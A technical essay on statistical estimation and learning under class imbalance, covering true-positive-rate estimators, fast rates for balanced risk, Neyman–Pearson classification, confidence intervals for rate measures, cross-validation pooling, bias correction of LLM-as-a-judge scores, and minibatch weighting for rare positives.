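*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) proves that no procedure beats the rate 1/√n when each combination of group and label has a fixed, positive probability. Because these probabilities are fixed, the result does not show what happens as one of them shrinks. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) gives a bound that depends on m, the number of examples in the rarer class. It allows a much richer set of distributions and shows that the worst-case excess risk of any algorithm is at least 1/(600·m^(1/3)).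 If the excess risk shrinks at that rate, halving it takes eight times as many examples of the rarer class, compared with four times as many at the rate 1/√(nπ).

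## Does it help to know the class proportion or to fix the class counts?

Knowing the class proportion π barely improves an estimate of the TPR, and an estimator that relies on it can have ten times the variance of the usual one. Fixing the class counts in advance helps much more. If 1% of cases are positive, 738 positives from a separate source estimate the TPR about as precisely as 73,800 cases drawn at random. However, the resulting sample contains no information about π or any quantity that depends on it.

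### Two estimators of the true positive rate

Suppose a classifier, chosen in advance, correctly labels H of the n₊ positives in a random sample of n examples. If we know the class proportion π, we can estimate the TPR by H/(nπ), the number of hits divided by the expected number of positives. Unlike the usual estimate, H/n₊, this one is decomposable, because it is an average over all n examples in which each hit contributes 1/π and every other example contributes 0.

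Each example is a hit with probability π·TPR, so H has a binomial distribution with variance nπ·TPR·(1 − π·TPR). Dividing by (nπ)² gives

Var(H/(nπ)) = TPR·(1 − π·TPR) / (nπ).

For the usual estimate, first fix the number of positives. If n₊ is at least 1, H is binomial with n₊ trials, so H/n₊ has mean TPR and variance TPR·(1 − TPR)/n₊. The mean is the same for every such n₊, so the estimate is unbiased given at least one positive. Averaging the variance over n₊ gives

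Var(H/n₊) ≈ TPR·(1 − TPR) / (nπ).

The exact value is slightly higher because the average of 1/n₊ exceeds 1/(nπ). When positives are rare, the difference is 0.2% with 500 expected positives and 13% with 10.

With π = 0.01 and TPR = 0.9, the two numerators are 0.892 and 0.09, so the decomposable estimate has 9.9 times the variance. To see why, write it as

H/(nπ) = (H/n₊) · (n₊/(nπ)).

The second factor depends only on whether the sample happens to contain more or fewer positives than expected. If a sample has 550 positives when 500 were expected, H/(nπ) estimates a perfect classifier's TPR as 1.10, while H/n₊ gives exactly 1. This chance variation in the number of positives adds TPR²·(1 − π)/(nπ) to the variance of H/(nπ), which is most of the total when the TPR is high.

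Counting misses instead of hits removes most of the excess in that case. If M is the number of misses, the estimate 1 − M/(nπ) is also decomposable and unbiased. The table gives the standard deviations of the three estimates for 50,000 examples with π = 0.01.

| TPR | H/(nπ) | 1 − M/(nπ) | H/n₊ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| 0.90 | 0.042 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
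| 0.99 | 0.044 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |

Both decomposable estimates have the form [H − β·(n₊ − nπ)]/(nπ), with β = 0 for hits and β = 1 for misses. The β term corrects for an unusual number of positives. The best choice is β = TPR, which gives a variance of TPR·(1 − TPR)/(nπ). By the Cramér–Rao inequality, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance, even if π is known. Nobody knows the TPR in advance, but H/n₊ achieves practically the same variance without requiring either the TPR or π. Knowing π therefore doesn't help unless the sample is so small that the expected number of hits is about one or fewer.

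The same holds for balanced accuracy. If TPR and 1 − FPR are both 0.9, the version with known π has 9.6 times the variance of the usual one at π = 0.01. At π = 0.5 the variances are equal, and the version with known π is accuracy.

Survey statisticians have long used both kinds of estimator. Suppose we sample n people from a population of N, of whom Nπ are positive, and each person has probability n/N of being included. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each sampled person by N/n, so H hits in the sample give an estimate of H·N/n hits in the population. Dividing by the known number of positives, Nπ, gives H/(nπ). The Hájek estimator instead divides by the number of positives estimated from the same sample, n₊·N/n, which gives H/n₊. Errors in its numerator and denominator tend to cancel.

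*Learning from Survey Training Samples* (2016) studies classifiers trained on a loss with Horvitz–Thompson weights when the inclusion probabilities are known. It bounds the excess risk by a term of order √(κ·ln N/n), where κ is the average inclusion probability divided by the smallest one. Rarely sampled cases therefore weaken the bound, much as rare positives do. *Complex sampling designs* (2019) extends the theory to more general ways of drawing the sample. Survey designers choose the inclusion probabilities, but the class proportion usually has to be estimated.

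### What estimating π costs

Estimating π does have an effect on a trade-off between the two kinds of error. The balanced error is the average of the miss rate and the FPR. If we write it as a reweighted loss and replace π with π̂ in the weights, its population value becomes

½·[(π/π̂)·(1 − TPR) + ((1 − π)/(1 − π̂))·FPR].

The two rates are now multiplied by different random factors. With 50,000 examples and π = 0.01, the standard deviation of n₊ is about 22. If a sample has 478 positives instead of the expected 500, the miss rate is multiplied by 1.046 and the FPR by 0.9996. The best classifier for this shifted measure predicts positive when η(x), the probability that the case is positive, is at least 0.956%, compared with 1% for the true balanced error.

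The shift does little harm. Suppose a score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean 0 for negatives and 2 for positives. Balanced accuracy is highest when the score threshold is 1. Thresholding the exact η at this sample's π̂ would move the score threshold to 0.977. The TPR would rise by 0.0054 and the FPR by 0.0056, so balanced accuracy would fall by only 0.00006. Near the best threshold, the changes in the two rates almost cancel, and the loss in balanced accuracy grows with the square of the shift. Since the relative error of π̂ is of order 1/√(nπ), the loss is of order 1/(nπ) in smooth cases like this one.

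A permanent mismatch is more serious than the one between π̂ and π, which disappears as the sample grows. Xu and colleagues show that training with one set of class weights and evaluating with another can leave an error that no amount of data removes.

In practice η also has to be estimated, usually from the same data, and its error can cancel the error in π̂. When the model is correct, logistic regression fitted to a sample with too few positives underestimates the odds of a positive by the same factor as π̂/(1 − π̂) underestimates the population odds, apart from ordinary estimation error. In the sample with 478 positives, both are about 4.4% too low, so comparing the fitted probabilities with π̂ gives the right rule. Comparing them with the true π would bring back the error, as using π does in H/(nπ), and the classifier would miss slightly too many positives.

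### The open question about fast rates

*Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) analyses training with weights of this kind when the target class proportions are known (half and half for the balanced risk) and those in the training population are estimated. Aghbalou and colleagues point out that its main results require π to stay above a fixed positive constant. Their own fast rate of order 1/(nπ) does not require this, but it applies to the excess risk weighted by π̂.

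They could easily replace π̂ with π in the size of the bound, because π̂(1 − π̂) is very likely to be at least half of π(1 − π). They left open whether the risk itself could be weighted by the true π. The difficulty is that one classifier can be better than another on positives and worse on negatives. Suppose classifier A's miss rate is 20 percentage points higher than classifier B's, and its FPR is 20 points lower. The two have the same balanced error, but with the weights from the sample of 478 positives, their errors differ by 0.0046. This exceeds 1/(nπ) = 0.002, so the change of weights seems to bring back a term of the slow order 1/√(nπ).

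The answer to their question is yes, by a short argument under the assumptions they already make. Let ĝ be the trained classifier, g* the classifier in the class with the lowest true balanced risk, and e the true balanced risk of ĝ minus that of g*. On a fresh example, let Z be the loss of ĝ minus the loss of g*.

- The Bernstein condition, with constant B, implies that the average of Z² among positives is at most 2Be/(1 − π). The average of Z among positives is therefore at most √(2Be/(1 − π)) in absolute value. Two classifiers with nearly equal risk cannot differ by 20 points in each class.
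- Changing the weights from π to π̂ multiplies the average among positives by π/π̂, which differs from 1 by an amount of order 1/√(nπ). This changes the excess risk by at most a term of order √(Be/(nπ)). The change from the negatives is smaller.
- Let F be the fast-rate bound on the excess risk weighted by π̂. It also limits how far ĝ can be above g* in that risk, because g* cannot do better than the minimiser.

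If π is at most 1/2, it follows that

e ≤ F + C·√(B·e/(nπ)),

where C depends only on the confidence level. The last term is at most e/2 + C²B/(2nπ), since a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. Hence

e ≤ 2F + C²·B/(nπ).

Both terms on the right are of the fast order, so using the true π instead of π̂ keeps the fast rate but gives a larger constant. This agrees with the simulations by Aghbalou and colleagues, which used the true π and still showed the fast rate.

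The argument does not seem to have appeared in print. Ahmad and colleagues bound the true balanced risk for oversampled data, but only at the slow rate. A theorem in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) offers another route. It was developed for data whose distribution drifts over time, so it allows each observation to come from a different distribution. Once we condition on the labels, our data fit this setting, because positives and negatives come from different distributions. If each positive has weight 1/(2n₊) and each negative has weight 1/(2n₋), the expected weighted loss is exactly the true balanced risk, which does not depend on π̂.

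Their theorem replaces the sample size with an effective sample size, equal to 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For these weights it is 4n₊n₋/n, or 1,980 for 500 positives and 49,500 negatives. The excess risk shrinks like 1 over this number, apart from factors that depend on the richness of the class and the confidence level. But the theorem compares the trained model with the best of all possible functions, so it gives a fast rate only if the class contains a function very close to the best one. It also assumes that any two functions in the class differ by similar amounts on positives and on negatives.

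Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, prove an analogous result for the risk within groups of cases, such as demographic groups. For a finite class of predictors, the excess risk in a group can shrink like one over the expected number of examples from that group, although the actual number is random. They define groups by features, not labels, so the theorem doesn't cover the two classes here, but it does show that a random count need not prevent a fast rate. Their condition has to hold within each group, and the same predictor still achieves the slow rate in groups where the condition fails.

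### Sampling each class separately

An investigator can decide in advance how many positives and negatives to collect, instead of drawing cases at random. Medical case-control studies, for example, recruit a set number of people with a disease and a set number without it. The class counts are then constants, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without conditioning.

To estimate each rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the investigator needs 738 positives for the TPR and 738 negatives for the FPR, whatever π is. Estimating balanced accuracy to within the same error takes 369 examples of each class, compared with about 18,600 examples sampled at random when π = 0.01.

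These savings are in negatives, since the random sample of 18,600 contains only 186 positives, about half as many as the sample with equal classes. For a given total sample size, the best ratio of positives to negatives is |a| to |b|, where a and b are the coefficients of the two rates, so equal classes are best for balanced accuracy if all examples cost the same. If a positive costs k times as much as a negative, the ratio of negatives to positives should be √k times larger. For k = 100, that means 203 positives and 2,030 negatives, which together cost 40% less than 369 of each.

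Whether separate sampling saves work also depends on where the positives come from. A disease registry can supply 738 patients directly, but if the only way to find positives is to examine random cases, separate sampling doesn't reduce the number to examine. The positives must also be a random sample of all positives. If a hospital supplies mainly patients with advanced disease, which is easier to detect, the estimated TPR will be too high however many patients it supplies.

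A sample with chosen class counts cannot reveal π, or precision, the share of predicted positives that are truly positive. Take a classifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. On 738 examples of each class, it would produce about 664 hits and 37 false alarms, a precision of 95%. In a population with π = 0.01, the precision is

π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495),

or 15%. An outside estimate of π allows this conversion, but the result may still be poor. The guarantee for 738 negatives permits an error of 0.05 in the FPR, so the true FPR could be 0.10, which would reduce the precision to 8%, or it could be close to 0, which would make the precision close to 100%.

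### Neyman–Pearson classification

Neyman–Pearson classification usually starts from samples with fixed class counts. It seeks the lowest miss rate among classifiers whose FPR is at most some limit α. For example, a hospital might want to detect as many cancers as possible while raising false alarms for at most 5% of healthy patients. Neither the objective nor the limit depends on π. The name comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which thresholding the likelihood ratio is optimal when both class distributions are known. Aghbalou and colleagues note that the balanced risk can be seen as the Lagrangian form of this problem, which penalizes false alarms instead of limiting their rate.

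Kalan and Kpotufe, in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2024), divide sets of classifiers with VC dimension d into hard ones, for which the excess miss rate shrinks like √(d/n₊) in the worst case, and easy ones, for which the worst-case rate is either d/n₊ or 0, ignoring logarithmic factors. They assume that the learner knows the distribution of negatives and that α is below 1/2.

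A set of classifiers is hard if, for some three points, one classifier labels only the first positive and another labels only the second positive. The learner may then have to judge which of the two finds more positives, and an estimate of that difference has an error of order 1/√n₊.

In an easy set, the classifiers that meet the limit are nested like thresholds on a score, so each labels positive everything that a stricter one does. If one of them is the most permissive, the learner can choose it without seeing any positives. If there is no such classifier, the learner only needs to find out whether a more permissive classifier would catch more positives. One positive in the region between two classifiers is enough to show that it would, which explains the faster rate.

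| Classifiers | Distribution of negative scores | Worst-case excess miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Positive if the score is at least some threshold | Standard normal | 0 |
| The same | Half standard normal, half at the single value 1.645; α = 2.5% | of order 1/n₊ |
| Positive above a threshold, or positive below one | Chosen to make the problem hard | of order 1/√n₊ |

In the middle row, a threshold of exactly 1.645 gives an FPR of 52.5%, but every higher threshold meets the limit. There is no lowest permitted threshold, so whichever one the learner picks, some positives could lie between it and 1.645.

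The ordinary error rate has no such division, because its worst-case rate is never faster than 1/√n when there is more than one classifier to choose from. Whether a set is easy depends on more than its richness. For example, the set of classifiers that each label a single point positive is hard, although it has the same VC dimension, 1, as thresholds on a score, which are easy. In practice, most sets are hard, including linear rules with at least two features.

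If the distribution of negatives is also unknown, the learner needs permission to exceed α by some slack ε₀. Staying within this slack takes on the order of (d + ln(1/δ₀))/ε₀² negatives, where δ₀ is the probability of failure and logarithmic factors are again ignored. The positives then determine the excess miss rate as before, and the same sets are hard. The condition for a rate of 0 becomes stricter. Thresholds on an integer score still satisfy it, but for thresholds on a real-valued score the worst case is now of order 1/n₊.

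### Shifted distributions and abstention

The theory assumes that the training examples of each class come from the same distribution as future ones. *Neyman-Pearson Classification Under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner with a few examples from the population of interest (the target) and many from a related one (the source). Earlier work allowed only the distribution of positives to differ between the two. This paper allows both class distributions to differ, so a classifier that meets the false-positive limit on source data may violate it on target data.

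Their method first uses the target data to find classifiers that approximately meet the limit and have nearly the lowest miss rate. It then finds the strictest limit on the source, no lower than α, that at least one of these classifiers satisfies, and discards the classifiers that exceed it. Finally, it uses the source positives to choose among the rest, unless the source positives conflict with the target positives. For convex surrogate losses, they prove that the excess miss rate is never more than a constant times 1/√n₊, where n₊ is the number of target positives. The excess can be lower if the source is informative, and the method can be used without knowing in advance whether it is.

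They tested it on detecting heavy rain at one location with data from another. The target had 40 examples of each class, the source had between 50 and 950 of each, and the limit was 10%. With an informative source, both error rates were lower than with target data alone. With an uninformative source, the method performed about as well as training on target data alone, while training only on the source gave many misses. These results are averages over 10 trials per setting. The theorem does not cover samples this small, since it requires more than 21,000 target negatives for 95% confidence and a limit of 10%.

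A different problem arises when the classes overlap so much that no classifier can keep both error rates low. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, let the classifier abstain on uncertain cases, which a human can then review. They limit the error rate in each class among the cases that receive a decision, and try to keep abstentions as few as possible. If a classifier decides 300 of 500 positives and gets 15 of those 300 wrong, its error rate for positives is 5%.

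Conditioning on the labels does not fix this denominator, because the number of decided cases depends on the classifier's thresholds. For one pair of thresholds, also conditioning on the number of decided cases makes the error count binomial. But the method searches over many pairs, and each pair gives a different set of decided cases. Rava and Gang therefore link all the pairs within a class to one random sequence and calculate the probability that any bad pair passes their test. Both error rates are then within their limits with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee holds for any score trained on separate data, and it still holds if π changes, provided that the distributions within the classes do not.

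The simulations used normally distributed classes, 500 calibration examples of each class, limits of 10% on both error rates and δ = 5%. When the class means were two standard deviations apart, the method abstained on 42.2% of cases, compared with 19.4% for the best rule based on the true distributions. At three standard deviations, the figures were 1.7% and 0%. Across the separations shown, at most 0.5% of runs violated either limit, which suggests that the method is more conservative than necessary. A competing method that only required the observed error rates to be within the limits abstained less, but violated at least one limit in 49.5% to 77.3% of runs.

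Rava and Gang also bound the extra abstentions caused by limited calibration data. Under smoothness conditions, the bound is of order √(ln m/m), where m is the number of calibration examples in the smaller class.

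## How uncertain is a score measured on a test set?

Finley's record gives a Youden's J of 0.523 with a standard error of about 0.070, and an accuracy of 0.966 with a standard error of about 0.0032. Nearly all the uncertainty in J comes from the 51 tornadoes. The same calculation works for any linear rate measure, provided nobody used the test set to choose the classifier. It needs more care when positives are few, examples depend on each other, or scores come from cross-validation or a language model judge.

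### The standard error

With the labels fixed, the sample TPR has variance TPR·(1 − TPR)/n₊ and the sample FPR has variance FPR·(1 − FPR)/n₋. The two sample rates are independent, so for the measure a·TPR − b·FPR + c the two variances add, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient. The standard error is therefore

√(a²·TPR·(1 − TPR)/n₊ + b²·FPR·(1 − FPR)/n₋).

In practice the population rates are unknown, so the sample rates replace them in the formula. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the sample value. The following table gives the results for Finley's forecasts, with a = 51/2,803 and b = 2,752/2,803 for accuracy. The last column shows the effect of turning one missed tornado into a hit.

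| Measure | Value | Standard error | Effect of one more hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.549 | 0.070 | 1/51 = 0.0196 |
| FPR | 0.026 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Youden's J | 0.523 | 0.070 | 1/51 = 0.0196 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.761 | 0.035 | 1/102 = 0.0098 |
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.0032 | 1/2,803 = 0.0004 |

Stephenson uses the same formula and reports a standard error of 0.069 for J. The interval runs from 0.386 to 0.660, so Finley clearly did better than the ignoramus, whose J is 0.

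The usual binomial formula for all 2,803 forecasts gives accuracy a slightly larger standard error, 0.0034, because it also allows for chance variation in the number of tornadoes. The standard error of J is more than 20 times that of accuracy, but one more hit raises J by 0.28 of its standard error and accuracy by only 0.11 of its own. Accuracy's smaller standard error therefore doesn't make it the better way to detect skill at forecasting tornadoes. One more false alarm, however, lowers accuracy by 0.11 standard errors and J by only 0.005.

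### Normal, Wilson and exact intervals

The interval of ±1.96 standard errors relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when a class has few examples or a rate is close to 0 or 1. If a classifier finds all 10 positives in a test set, the estimated standard error of the TPR is 0, and the interval shrinks to the single point 1. Yet a classifier with a true TPR of 0.9 finds all 10 positives 35% of the time.

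The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of the population rate instead of from the observed rate. It contains every candidate that lies within 1.96 such standard errors of the observed rate. For an observed rate p̂ among n examples of a class, with z = 1.96, its ends are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end is the rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the rate at which a result at least as low has that probability.

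| Hits | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 of 51 | 0.412 to 0.686 | 0.414 to 0.677 | 0.403 to 0.689 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.714 to 1.086 | 0.596 to 0.982 | 0.555 to 0.997 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 to 1 | 0.722 to 1 | 0.692 to 1 |

With Finley's 51 tornadoes the choice hardly matters. With 10 positives it matters a great deal.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that even in large samples the normal interval can contain the true rate much less often than its nominal level. If the true rate is 0.005, a plausible FPR, a nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 negatives but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because exactly one false alarm among 592 negatives, which has a probability of 15%, gives an interval that ends just below 0.005.

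For 40 examples or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one. For larger samples they prefer a simpler interval that adds about two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the normal formula. They call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" because it often contains the true rate much more than 95% of the time. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives formulas for how much longer the exact interval is and how many more examples it requires. But the exact interval's coverage never falls below 95%, while the Wilson interval's drops to about 84% when the expected number of events is near 0.18, as with 1,000 negatives and an FPR of 0.00018.

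Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that error bars based on the normal approximation are usually much too small when a language model is tested on fewer than a few hundred items. For the TPR, the relevant count is the number of positives, so a test set of 5,000 items with only 20 positives is small.

Two Wilson intervals can be combined into an interval for J, a method that *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* calls "square-and-add". If the interval for the TPR runs from l₊ to u₊ and the one for the FPR from l₋ to u₋, the interval for J runs from

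J − √((TPR − l₊)² + (u₋ − FPR)²) to J + √((u₊ − TPR)² + (FPR − l₋)²).

A low J results from a low TPR or a high FPR, so the lower end of the square-and-add interval uses the distance from the TPR to its lower limit and from the FPR to its upper limit. For Finley's forecasts, the interval is 0.388 to 0.651, close to the normal interval. For a classifier that finds all 10 positives and raises 99 false alarms among 990 negatives, J is 0.90. Square-and-add gives 0.622 to 0.917, while the normal interval is only 0.881 to 0.919 because it treats the TPR as known to be exactly 1.

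For other linear rate measures, each distance is multiplied by the absolute value of its coefficient before squaring. *A note on confidence interval estimation for a linear function* (Zou, Huang and Zhang, 2009) proposed this use of Wilson limits. It found that the intervals are narrower than those from an adjusted normal method, the approach in *An Improved Confidence Interval for a Linear Function of Binomial Proportions* (Price and Bonett, 2004), and that average coverage stays at the nominal level.

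### Examples that depend on each other

All these intervals assume that the examples are independent. In Finley's record, one storm system could bring tornadoes to neighbouring districts or persist from the morning forecast to the afternoon one. He probably hit or missed several tornadoes together, depending on whether he recognised the system. The 51 tornado occasions therefore carry less information than 51 independent ones, and the true standard error of J is larger than 0.070.

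The published counts don't show how much clustering increases the standard error. If positives come in clusters of size m, and the outcomes within a cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the TPR is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ. Clusters of three with a correlation of 0.5 would double the variance. The standard error of J would then be about 0.099, and the interval would run from 0.33 to 0.72. With the dates and districts of the forecasts, one could estimate the effect by resampling whole days instead of single forecasts.

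The same difficulty affects modern test sets. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) plans the precision of language-model tests by the number of sources as well as the number of problems. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a paper on autism classification, calculates a Wilson interval of 86.3% to 98.3% for 57 of 60 people classified correctly. It notes that this interval ignores effects shared by people from the same site and the variation from retraining the model or choosing among several.

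### Cross-validation

Cross-validation lets researchers test on every example in a small data set. They split the data into k folds and use each fold once to test a classifier trained on the others. To get a single score, they can average the k fold scores or pool the predictions into one confusion matrix and calculate the score once. If the folds are equally large, the two methods give the same accuracy but can give different balanced accuracies.

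Averaging the TPRs of separate folds also wastes information when the folds contain different numbers of positives. If four folds contain 1, 3, 6 and 10 positives, the single positive in the first fold gets as much weight as all 10 in the last. For a fixed classifier, the average then has twice the variance of the pooled TPR.

A fold may also contain no positives, which leaves its TPR undefined. With folds of 20 examples and π = 0.05, this happens with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Among 10 such folds, the chance that at least one has no positives is about 99%. If the true TPR is 0.9, software that records a TPR of 0 for these folds would give an average of about 0.58. Skipping these folds does not bias the average TPR of a fixed classifier, because whether a fold is skipped depends only on its labels.

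Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, compared ways to combine results across folds into a single F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. One example is a text classifier tested on 1,504 documents, 15 of them positive, in four folds. Pooling the counts gives an F-measure of 58%, averaging the four F-measures gives 69%, and computing the F-measure from average precision and average recall gives 73%.

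They then simulated 10-fold cross-validation a million times on 1,000 cases, using a classifier whose true F-measure they had set. Only pooling was almost unbiased, and the other methods were most biased when positives were rare. Skipping folds in which the classifier predicted no positives made the F-measure too high, because it removed the folds where the classifier had failed. In another of their real examples, with 16 positives, the average F-measure was 67% when such folds counted as 0 and 89% when they were skipped, while the pooled value was 77%.

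Stratified folds, which all have nearly the same class proportions, solve most of the problem for linear rate measures. If every fold has the same numbers of positives and negatives, averaging the fold TPRs gives the pooled TPR, and likewise for the FPR. The folds that gave F-measures between 58% and 73% were stratified, with 3, 4, 4 and 4 positives. On the same folds, balanced accuracy is 96.2% by averaging and 96.0% by pooling. Stratification doesn't solve the problem for the F-measure because its denominator also depends on how many cases the classifier labels positive.

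Stratification isn't always possible. If each document can have many tags, usually no split balances every tag at once. If there are fewer positives than folds, some folds must have none. Pooling the counts works in both cases.

For the AUC, however, Forman and Scholz recommend averaging across folds. Pooling ranks scores from different folds together, and classifiers trained on different folds may score on different scales. In their example, the four folds had AUCs between 87% and 96%, averaging 92%, but ranking all the scores together gave 80%. Balanced accuracy uses only the predicted labels, so pooling doesn't compare scores across folds.

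An interval calculated from pooled counts is only approximate, because it treats the predictions of k classifiers as if they came from one. The classifiers are also related, since any two training sets in 10-fold cross-validation share eight of their nine folds. The simulations by Forman and Scholz don't address this, because they drew predictions at random from fixed rates and trained no classifiers.

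### Correcting the scores of a judge

When a language model judges other models' answers, correcting its scores takes two samples. The judge alone labels a large test set of n answers, and both the judge and humans label a smaller calibration set with m₊ positives and m₋ negatives. If a share π of the test answers are truly positive, the judge reports an expected share of

r = TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π) = FPR + J·π.

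Solving for π gives the correction

π = (r − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. Its denominator is J, so an error of 0.01 in r becomes an error of 0.01/J in π. To a first approximation, an error in the FPR is multiplied by (1 − π)/J and an error in the TPR by π/J. The variance of the corrected share is therefore about

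[r(1 − r)/n + π²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₊ + (1 − π)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₋] / J².

The last two terms are the variance of a linear rate measure with a = π/J and b = (1 − π)/J. Using the judge to label more test answers shrinks only the first term, so the calibration counts soon determine the width of the interval.

The judge that Collot and colleagues preferred in their example correctly flagged 63 of 83 policy violations and wrongly flagged 133 of 917 acceptable answers, so its J is 0.614. If it flags 20% of 10,000 new answers, the corrected share of violations is (0.200 − 0.145)/0.614, or 9.0%, with a 95% interval from 5.1% to 12.8%. With unlimited new answers, the interval would still be 5.3% to 12.6%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 19.2% to 20.8% and exclude the corrected value.

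Most of the uncertainty here comes from the 917 negatives, although there are far fewer positives. When violations are rare, the TPR has little influence on the correction, while any error in the FPR carries through to it almost in full. The balanced calibration set that Collot and colleagues call ideal is reasonable for measuring J, but 500 answers of each class would raise the calibration part of the standard error from 0.019 to 0.024 in this example. The best ratio of negatives to positives is about 8 to 1, close to the actual 11 to 1. Lee and colleagues' simpler allocation rule, for nearly perfect judges, would give about 3 to 1.

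The 83 violations, however, limit how precisely two judges can be compared. The rival judge has a J of 0.491 on the same answers, and the standard errors of the two scores are 0.048 and 0.055. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for the difference would run from −0.02 to 0.27, so the better score could be due to chance. Since both judges labelled the same answers, a paired comparison might be more precise, but it requires knowing which answers each judge got wrong.

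In simulations with a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.3 and 200 calibration labels, Lee and colleagues found that their corrected intervals contained the true share, π, about 95% of the time. Uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at a few values of π. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But their widths, 0.18 to 0.27, were too large to separate models of similar quality.

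The judge also has to be accurate for the correction to be useful, because the same human labels could estimate π directly, with variance π(1 − π)/m for m labels. If the two classes are equally common and the judge has equal error rates on them, the corrected estimate is more precise only when J exceeds 0.71, even with unlimited test answers. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none did better than the human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. In the example with 83 violations, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.020, while 1,000 human labels from the population of interest would give 0.009.

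Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) favour a different correction, prediction-powered inference, in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. It subtracts from r the amount by which the judge's positive share exceeds the human one on the calibration set. They prove that this estimator has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. In the same example, its standard error is 0.013. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are uninformative, so in large samples it should do no worse than the human labels alone.

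Their result requires the calibration and test answers to come from the same distribution. In the example, 8.3% of the calibration answers are violations but the judge flags 19.6%, so prediction-powered inference always subtracts 11.3 points from the percentage of test answers flagged. If 30% of the test answers were violations, the judge would flag 32.9%, and the estimate would be 21.6%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator would give 30%, because it uses the judge's TPR and FPR, which don't change with π as long as the judge behaves as before within each class.

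That condition can fail when developers calibrate a judge on one model's answers and use it for another's. Suppose that model A is right 80% of the time and model B 85%. The judge has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 on A's answers, but 0.7 and 0.3 on B's. It therefore marks 68% of A's answers and 64% of B's as right. Correcting both scores with A's rates gives 80% and 73%, so the better model still appears worse, and the gap has grown from 4 points to 7.

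Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal on real data, using questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The interval excluded the true difference. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. When the interval for J includes 0, the correction may be dividing by a number close to 0, and the variance formula above no longer applies. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, all with intervals. This requires human labels for both models' answers, which removes much of the saving from a shared calibration set.

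## What does non-decomposability cost in training?

Non-decomposability makes training only slightly harder for balanced accuracy and other linear rate measures. Once the class proportion π has been estimated, the measure becomes a reweighted loss that standard methods can minimise one example at a time, and π only needs to be estimated once. The G-mean and other measures that are not linear in the two rates need weights that change as the classifier improves. Training with a privacy guarantee raises a separate problem, because one person's record can change the weights on all other records in the same class or group.

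### Batches without positives

Developers train most large models by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm takes a small random batch of examples, calculates the gradient of the loss on the batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the model's parameters a short way in the opposite direction. If the loss is decomposable, this gradient is correct on average, however small the batch.

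The obvious way to train for balanced accuracy is to average a surrogate loss within each class of the batch and then average the two averages. With π = 0.01, a batch of 128 examples has 1.28 positives on average. It has none with probability 0.99¹²⁸, or 28%, and in that case the average over positives is 0/0, which is undefined.

As with cross-validation folds, skipping these batches introduces no bias, but it wastes 28% of all batches. Recording the missing average as 0 is worse, because the program still takes a step based on the negatives alone. On average, the positives then get only 72% of their intended weight, and the best classifier for the resulting loss labels a case positive when its probability η of being positive is at least 1.4%, instead of 1%.

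How much this matters depends on π. In the earlier example, where normally distributed scores average 0 for negatives and 2 for positives, the best balanced accuracy is 0.841, and training with the biased loss gives 0.838. At π = 0.001, 88% of batches have no positives, and balanced accuracy falls to 0.728. More training doesn't help, because the bias is the same at every step, but larger batches do, because they are more likely to include positives. At π = 0.01, a batch of 300 contains at least one positive 95% of the time.

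A better solution is to estimate π once from the whole training set and give each positive a weight of 1/(2π̂) and each negative a weight of 1/(2(1 − π̂)). At π = 0.01 these weights are 50 and 0.505. They don't depend on the batch, so even a single example gives a gradient that is correct on average for the reweighted loss. With a few hundred positives, the error in π̂ makes almost no difference, as the earlier example showed.

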